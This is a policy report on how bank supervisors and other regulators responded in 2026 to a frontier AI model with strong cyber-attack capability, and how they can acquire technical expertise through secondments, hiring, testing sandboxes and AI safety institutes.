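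Most European regulators had not been able to test the model, and some complained that they had not been kept informed, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said the authority's response was only starting, but that it had been hiring cyber specialists since it gained powers over banks' key IT suppliers.

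Several large US banks were using a test version of Mythos by then. US supervisors could ask these banks what the model had found in their systems, while the ECB had to question banks that mostly knew no more about the model than it did. The US supervisors' advantage did not depend on the skill of their own staff.

### May to August: written demands

Australia's two financial regulators issued written warnings before the UK did. On 30 April, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, sent its industry a letter on AI that warned about models such as Mythos. The conduct regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), published an open letter on 8 May.

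The UK's joint statement followed on 15 May, 38 days after the Mythos announcement. In it, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury told boards to learn enough about frontier AI to set a direction and oversee the people managing the risk. They told firms to find and repair more flaws, and do so faster, keep track of suppliers and open-source software, and recover quickly from disruption. Firms were also told to account for the threat in their spending, including spending on old systems that vendors no longer support. The statement included no deadline or request for firms to report back.

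CMORG supplied more practical detail. It ran a webinar on 14 May and published voluntary guidance in June, with help from the NCSC. According to Crisanto and colleagues, CMORG expected the time available for repairs to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes to hours.

The ECB held an industry event on 26 May to share good practice. A month later, Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to a member of the European Parliament that the ECB was encouraging banks to test themselves against a scenario of AI-driven attacks. She added that authorities had not used macroprudential tools (measures that protect the financial system as a whole, such as extra capital requirements) because they had judged that the available tools were not the best answer to cyber risk.

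The ECB took its strongest step on 7 July, 91 days after the announcement, when it demanded action plans from the banks it supervises directly. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told chief executives to fix without delay the weaknesses that supervisors had already found through inspections and a cyber stress test in 2024. The ECB also gave banks some of the time they would need by postponing an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February 2027 and offering to consider rescheduling inspections case by case.

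Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that euro-area banks were still excluded from Mythos at that point. The ECB was asking them to prepare for a model they could not try on their own systems. The Reuters journalist Francesco Canepa noted that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England had taken a softer tone on the same day.

Later in July the Bank of England set up another group, in which the most important UK-headquartered banks and market infrastructures share what they have learned from using frontier AI for cyber defence (Bank of England, *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*, 2026). The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part.

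In September the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), which drew on the forum's discussions, explained that banks need more than access to a powerful model to defend themselves. They also need a "harness", meaning the tools, workflows and controls around the model. The harness determines what information the model receives, who checks its findings and how those findings reach the engineers who fix the problems. Using several specialised AI agents to check each other's work can reduce false alarms, but staff may still receive more findings than they can handle, and smaller suppliers may have too few engineers to keep up. The Bank published these lessons for the industry without setting new expectations.

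Bailey also raised the issue internationally as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Anthropic agreed in May to brief FSB members, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. On 28 August Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. His two main requests, as summarised by the FSB (2026), were that authorities support the safe release and use of frontier models, and that financial firms make sure they and their critical suppliers can recover from an attack.

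According to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, Bailey also warned that many countries had no system for managing how their financial sectors deploy advanced AI. The FSB cannot make anyone comply, so the letter's effect depends on what national governments do.

### Autumn: recovery plans and banks' own AI

By October, supervisors were asking more specific questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The ECB and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

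The reporters relied on anonymous sources, but Bailey's July letter supports the part about recovery. The Bank was considering whether to expect more of the systems behind the most critical services. For example, it might expect firms to be able to rebuild these systems from scratch in an isolated environment, or switch to a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. Attacks on banks were also becoming less hypothetical. In October, CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

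In the same season, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave US bank examiners a framework for assessing "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework has sixteen components, including permitted uses, human control, testing and recovery from failures. The OCC advises examiners to focus more on what could go wrong than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

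This advice is sensible and gives a generalist examiner somewhere to start. But the framework covers AI that banks use in their normal business. It helps much less in judging whether a bank could withstand an attack by an outsider using a model like Mythos, which is the question Bessent and Powell raised in April. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. The OCC plans to update the document regularly, which will require staff who can tell when the advice is outdated.

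### Four ways of finding things out

Supervisors used four main methods to learn about the threat and about their firms' defences.

| Method | Examples | Who supplies the information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening firms and experts | Hong Kong, Singapore, Japan, CMORG in the UK | Banks, cyber agencies, technology companies | Banks may hide their failures from competitors and supervisors |
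| Questioning firms | ECB, US regulators | Each bank about itself | A bank may not know the answer or may flatter itself |
| Short targeted inspections | BaFin in Germany | The bank's systems and records | Needs skilled inspectors and reaches few banks at a time |
| Industry roundtables | APRA and ASIC in Australia | Whoever attends | Tends to produce general advice |

Bringing people together works best at the start, when a few people understand the threat and everyone else needs to hear from them. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority led the creation of a task force of public and private experts to exchange threat intelligence. In a June circular, it told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks would come at machine speed. Singapore's central bank formed a task force with the local banking association. Japan brought together financial firms, technology companies, government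 agencies and the central bank. The Financial Services Agency and the Bank of Japan then formally asked financial institutions to take short-term measures. Crisanto and colleagues describe all three efforts, but there is little public evidence of what officials learned in the meetings.

Supervisors can question every bank and compare the answers, but someone has to evaluate them. An examiner needs no technical training to find out whether a bank uses a Chinese model, but when a bank says it can control its AI agents, the examiner has to know what evidence would support that claim.

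Inspections let a supervisor check such claims for itself. On 12 May Mark Branson, the president of Germany's financial supervisor BaFin, announced that a new division would carry out short "IT spotlight" inspections. He said these take far less time than full reviews, so BaFin could complete more of them and respond faster to events, according to The Star's *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks* (2026). BaFin scheduled a wider reorganisation for 1 July, according to A&O Shearman's *BaFin strengthens anti-financial crime and cyber supervision*. An inspector could pick ten serious flaws from the past year and check how long a bank took to repair each one. That would probably reveal more than a long questionnaire, and it requires good knowledge of IT but little knowledge of AI models.

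APRA and ASIC held a series of roundtables on the risks that firms share, including their dependence on the same suppliers. In August they published what they had heard, with a checklist for boards and executives. APRA also urged firms with early access to frontier models to share what they learned with others. It warned about "sovereign access" risk, the danger that a foreign government's decision could cut firms off from an important AI provider. In June, for example, US export controls had temporarily blocked foreign users from Anthropic's newest models.

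### Why most authorities restated existing rules

Crisanto and colleagues compared responses in 11 jurisdictions and found that authorities generally reinforced existing rules on cyber risk and resilience instead of creating new ones for AI. Those rules already covered most of what firms needed to do. Under international standards from 2021, banks should identify their critical operations, map what those operations depend on, repair software and test their resilience. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) had applied since 2025. UK rules were already based on the assumption that disruption would happen, and required firms to manage its impact.

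Supervisors could enforce these requirements immediately, while new rules would have taken longer and might have targeted the wrong thing. In April, Bailey said that regulating too early can miss the target or distort the technology's development, and that regulating too late can let things get out of control.

This was arguably the right choice, because banks had to repair known flaws, limit access to their systems and practise recovery whether or not Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. The ECB didn't need an AI laboratory to tell banks to fix weaknesses that its own inspectors had found two years earlier. A new regime might have done harm by taking security staff away from repairs to write compliance documents. The ECB evidently saw this danger, since it postponed its own questionnaire.

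Restating the rules also had the advantage that a supervisor could do it without understanding the model. The UK joint statement's advice to repair faster was good, but it gave no figure. The clearest indication of speed came from CMORG's voluntary guidance, which the industry had helped to write. The authorities also stated in May that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled cyber practitioner could achieve, but did not explain which tasks they meant. In his letter to the Treasury Committee two months later, Bailey was much more careful about what the simulations had shown.

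The agreement among authorities is weaker evidence than it looks, because they relied on many of the same sources. The ECB's letter lists thirteen publications for banks to consult. Most come from cyber agencies and industry groups, and the list includes the UK joint statement and CMORG's guidance. If those sources overestimated or underestimated the threat, many supervisors could have made the same mistake.

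BaFin took a middle position. Bank-Verlag's *Managing Cyber Risks in the Era of Powerful AI Models* (2026) summarises an industry webinar in June at which BaFin described DORA and basic security as a solid foundation. BaFin said that banks also had to prepare for many more flaws and much less time to repair them, and that they needed a strategy for old systems that nobody can repair any longer.

Relying on existing rules was probably the best available response in April and May, when supervisors had little evidence and every bank could usefully start with the same work. The rules became less adequate once banks began to submit plans. A supervisor then has to decide whether a particular bank's two-week repair target is acceptable, and cannot determine that from the existing rules. Crisanto and colleagues largely approve of this approach but also see a need to close remaining gaps in the rules.

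### Did existing forums make the response faster?

The speed of a country's response depended on more than whether it had standing forums. In the UK, CMORG already brought together banks and authorities, its AI taskforce dated from 2024, and the Bank was working with AISI. But APRA wrote to its industry 15 days before the UK's joint statement, and the US called in its bank chiefs on the day of the announcement.

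These comparisons are rough. APRA's letter covered AI more generally, so it may have begun drafting it before Mythos was publicly known. The US meeting only required officials to pass on a warning, while three UK authorities had to agree on a text. The ECB took more than twice as long as the UK but asked much more of its banks.

CMORG gave the UK a ready list of people to call, and talks began within five days, while Hong Kong, Singapore and Japan had to assemble new groups. This probably saved the UK weeks at most, since Hong Kong sent its circular to banks in June, the same month that CMORG published its guidance.

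The Bank's decision to create the information-sharing forum in July also suggests that the earlier groups left a need unmet. The AI Consortium had concentrated on how finance uses AI, and CMORG covered the resilience of the whole sector. Neither was designed specifically for the largest firms to compare detailed experience of defending themselves with frontier models. Existing forums helped supervisors find the right people quickly, but supervisors still had to learn about the new models from AISI, the NCSC, the developers and the few firms with access.

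### What changed and what was only promised

Several of the year's most promising measures were still plans when authorities described them. BaFin had announced spotlight inspections but not yet reported the results. Hong Kong was developing a new framework for testing cyber resilience, and Singapore's taskforce was to write guidance. In July the Bank of England was preparing a consultation on cyber risk and considering tougher standards for recovery.

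The documented results are more modest. Supervisors published guidance and checklists, the ECB freed up some of its banks' time, and the Bank's new forum produced practical advice on using AI for defence. The FCA reviewed how frontier AI could affect cyber resilience at several firms, and found that the discovery of flaws was speeding up faster than the firms' ability to respond. This finding is more informative than most of the year's warnings because it is based on a comparison of actual firms, but it does not show that supervision has reduced the problem.

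No authority has published evidence that supervisors' actions have led banks to repair flaws or restore services faster. Bailey wrote in July that many firms were already using the latest AI models available to them to strengthen their defences, but they had good reasons to do so without prompting from supervisors.

The ECB is in the best position to find out more. It intends to compare the banks' action plans, which were due on 31 October, and share its conclusions with them. The plans can only show what banks intend to do, so to find out whether its letter made a difference, the ECB would also need to know how long each bank took to fix serious flaws before July and how long it takes now.

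## Bringing in people through secondments, hiring and training

The ECB asked 110 banks for action plans, and someone has to judge which are sound. A supervisor without enough people who can do this can borrow specialists from universities, other public bodies or industry, send its own staff to learn at a technical body such as AISI, or hire. Secondments are usually quicker to arrange than permanent hires, but borrowed specialists eventually return to their employers and can take most of the new knowledge with them.

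### Borrowing from universities and government

The best-documented scheme is the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), under which a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can borrow people from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), an assignment can last two years, with an extension of up to two more, and can be part-time. The specialist must have spent 90 days in a career post with the home employer, and the agreement should guarantee the same job or a comparable one on return.

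An agency can arrange a secondment through a written agreement with the home employer, without OPM's permission. The lead time therefore depends mainly on legal work, vetting and the university's willingness to release someone. With a standard contract ready, an agency could plausibly have a specialist at work within weeks. OPM says agencies underuse the scheme, partly because they wrongly believe it is cumbersome.

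Pay is less of an obstacle in secondments than in hiring. According to the *IPA toolkit* from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a research team inside the US government, people on this kind of secondment stay on their home employer's payroll. The agency can reimburse all, some or none of the cost.

The scheme has two limitations for work on frontier AI. Organisations other than governments and universities must normally prove non-profit status, which rules out the commercial companies that build the models. Professors are also not always independent of those companies. OPM lets agencies count some private consulting income as part of academic pay, so a supervisor should ask about consulting first.

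Britain has similar arrangements under a different law. Its civil service must normally recruit through open competition, and the Civil Service Commission, which polices this, treats secondments as exceptions. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists senior appointments that departments made under such exceptions between April and October 2025, including four academics seconded to the Foreign Office for 24 months each.

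### Borrowing from industry

The same list includes twelve lawyers on loan to the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, for between five and eight months. They came from law firms, which often represent companies before the regulator. The government's technology department runs a Digital Secondments Programme for private-sector specialists in fields such as AI and data engineering. Its one placement on the list was for six months. A financial, health or energy supervisor could copy either model.

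People from industry know things that academics often don't. A bank's engineer knows why a repair to a payment system takes nine days when it should take an afternoon according to the software maker's instructions. Someone from an AI company knows how models fail in use and what developers leave out of their published documents. Bringing these people in risks informational capture, in which a regulator depends on an industry for the facts and expertise it uses to judge that industry.

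A small pool of experts makes this harder to avoid. NACD's *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door*, an account by an academic who spent a year at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), observes that six accounting firms audit more than 90% of the country's major listed companies. The SEC therefore has to recruit mostly from those six. Few companies build frontier models, and the AI Security Institute has also recruited from them. Its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

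Some industry advisers keep their jobs while they advise. Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the UK Treasury reappointed two serving bank technology executives as AI champions for financial services, including the chief information officer of Starling Bank. Their task is to help the sector adopt AI, and working at a bank helps with that. But their bank jobs would create a serious conflict of interest if they were judging whether banks' defences were good enough.

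### Sending supervisors to a technical body

A supervisor can also send its own examiners on secondment, since they already know the sector and will come back afterwards. At AISI, an examiner could learn how testers build a cyber range, why they discard some runs, and what a score does not measure. This knowledge is close to the expertise needed to challenge a specialist's briefing.

There appears to be no public record of a financial, health or energy regulator exchanging staff with AISI or its counterparts abroad. AISI says its staff include people from AI companies, universities, non-profits, start-ups, the prime minister's office and the national security community, but it doesn't mention anyone from a sectoral supervisor. *Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI innovation*, by the law firm TLT, says the Bank works with AISI on the risks that AI agents pose to financial stability,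 but describes a collaboration between institutions, not a staff exchange. Some exchanges may have gone unreported, since short postings between public bodies rarely make the news.

Secondments should be legally simple, since one public body can lend staff to another, and American agencies can use the IPA to send people to universities and non-profits. Getting national security clearance will probably be slower, as it can take months. AISI handles unreleased models and works with the security services, so it may not be able to show much to a visitor without clearance.

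The other drawback is that the supervisor loses a good examiner for half a year, perhaps during a capability shock. The examiner may then leave for a bank that will pay more for their new skills. The IPA partly addresses this risk by requiring federal employees who go out on assignment to serve the government afterwards for as long as they were away, or repay the assignment's expenses, though not their salary.

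### Hiring

AISI has done more than any other British public body to speed up the hiring of AI specialists. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, and open competition in the civil service could not be nearly that fast.

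The Commission responded with a "class approval". AISI and the Commission agreed in advance on the kind of role AISI could fill and how it would choose people, including several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then appoint anyone who met those conditions without asking permission each time, and it reported the appointments afterwards. The Commission allowed a small number of posts at first, then raised the limit after checking that AISI was keeping to the conditions. It has since extended the method to other organisations.

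The Civil Service Commission does not give AISI's average hiring time, so it is unclear how close AISI came to one week. In August 2026 the Commission began publishing monthly figures on how long it takes to process requests for exceptions, which should help other bodies plan. Ofgem and the medicines regulator employ civil servants and could ask for a class approval of their own. The Bank of England and the FCA do not, so they can change their hiring procedures without asking the Commission.

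Hiring quickly meant hiring for fixed terms. The Commission's 2025 list includes 15 senior AISI appointments, among them research engineers and the head of alignment, all for 24 months. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 34-fold during such a contract. A fixed term is therefore less of a drawback than in most professions, because a specialist who stopped learning on the first day would be of little use by the end. But a supervisor that relies on these contracts has to start looking for a replacement after about a year.

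Pay is a constraint, but perhaps a smaller one than supervisors fear. *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from the AI Security Institute (AISI), offers £100,000 to £162,500. Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* describes a more senior post, overseeing a team of 500 that includes AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. But AISI can offer recruits early access to unreleased models and a great deal of computing power, which an energy regulator can't.

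Hundreds of people applied for two senior AI posts at the FCA in autumn 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026). One job is to lead research on AI agents and data science, including possible uses against financial crime. The other is to lead about 70 people who protect the FCA's own technology. Both jobs are mainly about the FCA's own systems, so filling them well might do little to help an examiner who has to judge a bank's defences against a model like Mythos. A supervisor that wants to hire people for that kind of technical judgment has to include it in the job description.

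Many of the people a regulator needs are cyber security specialists rather than AI researchers, and every government department wants these specialists too. In March 2026 the UK government announced a cyber profession with a central hub to speed up recruitment (Trendall, 2026, *Cyber profession plans unveiled*).

The four routes compare roughly as follows. The lead times are estimates because official guidance usually specifies how long a posting can last but seldom how soon it can start.

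| Route | Legal vehicle | Likely lead time | Pay | Clearance | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow from a university or public body | IPA agreement (US), secondment as an exception (UK civil service) | 3 to 8 weeks with a standard contract | Home salary, with the cost shared by agreement | Supervisor's own vetting, plus national security clearance for classified material | Test methods and notes, if a permanent colleague worked alongside |
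| Borrow from industry | Secondment contract with the employer | 1 to 3 months, including conflict checks | Home salary, which the supervisor should refund if it can | The same, plus a check for financial interests | The same, but the employer also learns how the supervisor works |
| Send an examiner to a technical body | Loan or secondment, IPA for some US hosts | 1 to 3 months, then the posting itself | Normal salary, plus cover for the absence | Whatever the host requires | The examiner's new skills, for as long as the examiner stays |
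| Hire | Employment contract, permanent or fixed-term | 6 to 9 months, or weeks with advance approval | Public pay scale | Supervisor's own vetting, plus national security clearance for some posts | The specialist, until another employer offers more |

When a shock is already under way, only secondments can bring in people fast enough. An academic or government specialist is the safest first choice for questions about models, while a bank's engineer is more useful for questions about repairs. The supervisor should start recruiting the same day, because a slow hiring process will outlast the secondment.

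### Does moving between industry and regulator corrupt judgment?

Economists offer two main explanations of this "revolving door". On the capture view, officials are lenient with firms that might later employ them. On the expertise view, often called "regulatory schooling", firms hire former officials for what they know. Officials then have a reason to be strict, or to favour complicated rules, because both make their knowledge more valuable.

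Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used online career profiles to track job moves between 1988 and 2013 by 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. When enforcement was strict, more officials left for industry and more people joined the regulators. This fits the expertise view better than the capture view, which predicts that fewer officials would leave at such times because being strict would hurt their chances of an industry job.

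The same data show that good people are hard to keep. About 88% of those who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64% of those who joined two decades later did. The most educated left soonest, and departures rose when the economy was doing well. AI specialists are highly educated and their industry is booming, so a supervisor should expect to lose many of them early. Lucca and colleagues warn that their evidence covers broad flows of staff and cannot rule out favours in particular cases.

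Evidence from firms that hire former officials supports the same conclusion. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied executives at US financial firms between 2001 and 2015. When a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. In the following quarter, the firm-specific part of its share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firm also borrowed less. The price rise alone could mean that investors expected favours, but Shive and Forster found scant sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before or after the hire, although they could see only public enforcement.

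Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the revolving door comes with tradeoffs*, reached a less reassuring conclusion by studying officials still in office, using records of 22 million US federal employees from 2004 to 2021. Senior officials whose pay exceeds a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their former agency on its business for a year after leaving. In 33 agencies, an unusually large number of people earned just below the threshold. On average, 49% of staff in these agencies responded to the rule, giving up about $6,400 a year to avoid the restriction.

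The restriction did not apply at the SEC until 2014, which created something close to an experiment. Once it applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold had worse prospects in industry and brought more enforcement actions. This supports the capture view, and it is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between enforcement and departures.

Both explanations can be true. A firm can hire an official for real expertise, and the hope of that job can still make the official a little gentler beforehand. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) examined the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions and found that expertise can also cost the public money. After a firm appointed someone who had left a government agency within the past two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency rose by 74% to 87%, which Emery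 and Faccio attribute mainly to knowledge. But firms with former officials were also more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the resulting price increases were 24% larger.

Health regulators have the same problem. Emery and Faccio cite a study which found that 15 of 55 medical reviewers who assessed cancer drugs for the Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010 later worked or consulted for drug companies. They also cite research which found that 38% of American insurance commissioners moved into the insurance industry after their terms. Those who did had been more lenient while in office, and oversight was stricter where state law limited such moves.

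Most of this research is about officials who leave for industry. There is less evidence about people who come from it, as industry secondees do. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, point out that cooling-off periods, which keep new officials away from decisions about their former employers, are common but little tested. They studied SEC staff who review companies' filings. In a later article from the McCombs School of Business, *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, they argue that the usual one or two years may be too short. Old loyalties take several years to fade and can extend to others with ties to the former employer.

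A six-month secondee doesn't stay long enough to reach that point. A secondee from a bank already knows who their next employer will be and when that job starts, whereas an official may never join a bank. This makes the secondee's temptation to be lenient stronger, but also easier to guard against, because everyone can see where it comes from.

### The terms of a sound secondment

The agreement should begin with a specific question, because a secondee told only to "advise us on AI" will spend six months in meetings. A bank regulator could ask how quickly an attacker with a public model could exploit a flaw in the remote-access software that its ten largest banks use, and how long each bank took to install the last three fixes. The US Office of Personnel Management has a similar requirement. Every agreement under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act must state the assignment's goals and briefly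 describe how the two sides will reach them.

The supervisor should then pair the secondee with a permanent employee, who shares the work from the first week and has time set aside for it. This is the most important term for a supervisor that wants to learn, but a busy one will be tempted to skip it. Pairing also keeps authority with permanent staff. Under the IPA, a secondee may lead a project but may not rate or discipline federal staff. A supervisor could similarly reserve every decision about a firm for its own officials.

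Recusal rules determine which matters a secondee must stay out of. US criminal law forbids someone on an IPA assignment from taking part in a matter in which they or their organisation have a financial interest. That would keep a bank's engineer out of the bank's own inspection, but the findings of Kubic and colleagues suggest going further. The engineer should also stay out of decisions about close competitors and major suppliers, and someone from an AI company should not assess that company's models or a rival's. If these recusals would leave the secondee with no useful work, the supervisor should seek someone from a different employer.

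It also needs to limit the secondee's access to confidential data. A list of flaws that a bank has not yet repaired would help an attacker and interest a competitor. To answer the question about remote-access software, the secondee needs to know how many days each repair took, but the permanent colleague can remove the banks' names first. The secondee should work on the supervisor's machines and lose access on the last day.

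A normal cooling-off period doesn't work for a secondee who returns to their employer immediately, so the restriction has to apply to what the secondee works on. For a year, say, the secondee doesn't handle the employer's dealings with the supervisor or work on any matter from the secondment. General rules are not a reliable way to do this. The UK government's *Business appointment rules for Crown servants* allow a waiting period of up to two years before a departing official takes a new job, but enforcement is weak. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reports that an official watchdog said in July 2026 that the government should explore sanctions for breaches. It is safer to put the restriction in the contract and have the employer sign it.

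Kalmenovitz and colleagues' estimates suggest that supervisors should not rely too heavily on such restrictions. In their model, extending the American ban from one year to two reduces leniency by only 0.5%, partly because officials can avoid the ban by staying below the pay threshold. Making lenient officials twice as likely to face a reprimand would reduce leniency by 50%, but it would also reduce the supply of recruits by 4.1%. The model covers permanent staff, but its results still favour having a second person check the secondee's work over writing a longer ban. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) argues that restrictions should differ by agency and by the job a former official takes, which is another reason to write them separately for each secondment.

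Finally, the secondee should leave a written handover with the test materials, the assumptions behind each conclusion and the date by which someone should recheck it. Before the last week, the permanent colleague should repeat the main piece of analysis without help. If the colleague cannot do this, the supervisor has an answer to its original question but still lacks the skills to answer the next one.

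### Learning by testing

Existing staff can also learn by helping to test AI systems. The FCA does this through AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI applications with support from the regulator and Advai, a London AI-testing company. For its second group, the FCA (2026) chose eight firms, including Barclays, UBS and Experian. Their projects include AI agents that make payments, tools that help people with investments, and systems that detect money laundering.

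It also started quickly, with applications for the second group opening in January 2026 and testing beginning in April. The scheme covers how firms manage an AI system's risks and monitor it once customers are using it. An FCA official who works through those questions with an engineer has to decide what counts as a failure, how often to look for one, and who can switch the system off. That official will later find it much easier to notice when another firm's testing report has left something out.

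How much FCA staff learn depends on how the FCA and Advai divide the work. If Advai designs the tests and FCA staff read the results, most of the skill will stay with Advai. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Its most useful finding would be whether FCA staff can now design a test on their own.

The scheme covers only AI that firms choose to use. To learn about attacks from outside, a supervisor could ask a bank to let two examiners watch while it uses a frontier model to search its own code for vulnerabilities. The examiners would not need a laboratory to see how many findings are false and where repairs to the real ones are delayed.

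The EU wants regulators to learn in a similar way. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to set up an AI regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2026. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, following a plan they have agreed on. This teaches the company what the law requires and the regulator how the technology works. The FCA opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and by 2024 about 70% of EU countries had one.

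Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that AI sandboxes will be easy to run. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time and help only the few companies that get in. Companies may also stay away because taking part does not relax the rules or give them a presumption that their product complies. Ahern suggests that a lack of technical expertise may be one reason some countries never opened a financial sandbox. A regulator therefore needs some expertise before it can use a sandbox to gain more, and a secondee could provide that expertise for the first round.

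There is little research on whether sandboxes work. Ahern cites studies that link financial sandboxes to more venture capital investment. These studies show that investors like sandboxes, but they don't measure what officials learned. A supervisor could measure this at little expense by giving its staff the same flawed testing report before and after a round of tests and counting the errors they catch each time.

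### What Britain's capability funds bought

In February 2024 the UK government also announced £10 million to "prepare and upskill regulators" for AI, according to its *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. The fund was to pay for research and practical tools, such as new ways of examining AI systems. The government also asked key regulators to publish an account of their existing skills and plans by the end of April. The announcement did not list recipients, and there is little public information on what the money achieved.

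More is known about a second fund, worth £2.7 million, which the UK government announced in September 2025 in *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. Ofgem was to develop an AI tool to speed up approvals for clean energy infrastructure. The Civil Aviation Authority was to use AI to analyse air accident reports and speed up the adoption of drones, and the nuclear regulator was to help its industry use AI to manage dangerous waste. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), to which the FCA and three other regulators belong, received £800,000, or 30% of the total. It is spending the money on a digital library that helps companies find the rules that apply to them (DRCF, 2025).

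The fund's stated purpose was to streamline regulation and bring new technology to market faster. None of the projects that the government named was about judging what a frontier model could do to a bank, a hospital or a power network. They may all be good projects, and officials who build an AI tool will learn something about AI, but most of the £2.7 million did not go towards preparing for a capability shock.

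The sums were also small compared with the cost of specialists. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The 2024 fund of £10 million would keep it running for about eight weeks, and the 2025 fund of £2.7 million for about two. If one specialist costs a regulator £200,000 a year, including pension, equipment and other overheads, the 2024 fund would pay for 50 people for one year and the 2025 fund for 13. That is one or two people at best for each of the UK's regulators.

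A one-off fund also cannot pay permanent salaries. It suits work that ends before the money runs out, such as a six-month secondment or a round of joint testing. Permanent specialists need ongoing funding, which some regulators already have. The FCA and Ofgem recover their costs from the firms they oversee, so they could add a few posts without waiting for the next fund.

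## Using an AI safety institute as a shared technical service

With a few extra posts, the FCA or Ofgem could hire people able to question a specialist's report, but neither is likely to build its own cyber range or persuade several AI companies to hand over unreleased models. A shared technical service could do this work once on behalf of all regulators, and a government that already has an AI safety institute could build the service from there.

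### The British idea of a common pool

In Britain, the idea of a shared technical service for regulators predates the AI safety institute. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 study commissioned by the government's Office for AI, found that British regulators were short of AI expertise. It drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. Interviewees said their organisations struggled to attract and keep specialists. They valued the forums in which regulators already met, but these covered only some regulators and lacked secure funding.

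The study recommended an "AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub" that would map risks across sectors, look for gaps in the rules, train staff, build shared tools and help regulators share people and equipment. Joining would be voluntary, and both small and large regulators would benefit. The host would be a politically independent centre of excellence in AI. The Turing Institute, which produced the study, fitted that description well, which is a reason to give the choice of host less weight than the interview findings.

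The government does not appear to have created the hub, and other bodies now do some of the work planned for it. The DRCF coordinates four regulators, and the technology department set up a Central AI Risk Function. AISI opened in November 2023 to test the most advanced models, a task the plans for the hub had not mentioned. Britain therefore has a strong testing body and several forums, but no organisation whose main job is to answer regulators' technical questions.

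### What regulators can ask an institute for

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave AISI three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing safety research, and helping developers, government and others exchange information. AISI was to share findings with regulators where appropriate and could give technical support to parts of government. But it is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe and takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release a model. A medicines regulator therefore can't treat a good AISI result as approval for use in hospitals.

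Narrower requests are more realistic. A supervisor can ask the institute to test a particular model, help interpret a developer's claim about its safeguards, or design a test around a payment system or a hospital network. It can also ask for training, which AISI has already provided. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, told GovInsider (*Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*) that a course he developed there with a colleague had reached more than 400 civil servants.

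Urgent advice is the cheapest service to provide and can be the most valuable. When the UK authorities began talking to banks in April, AISI had not yet published its Mythos results. In a half-hour call, someone who had used similar models could have told officials which of Anthropic's claims were plausible.

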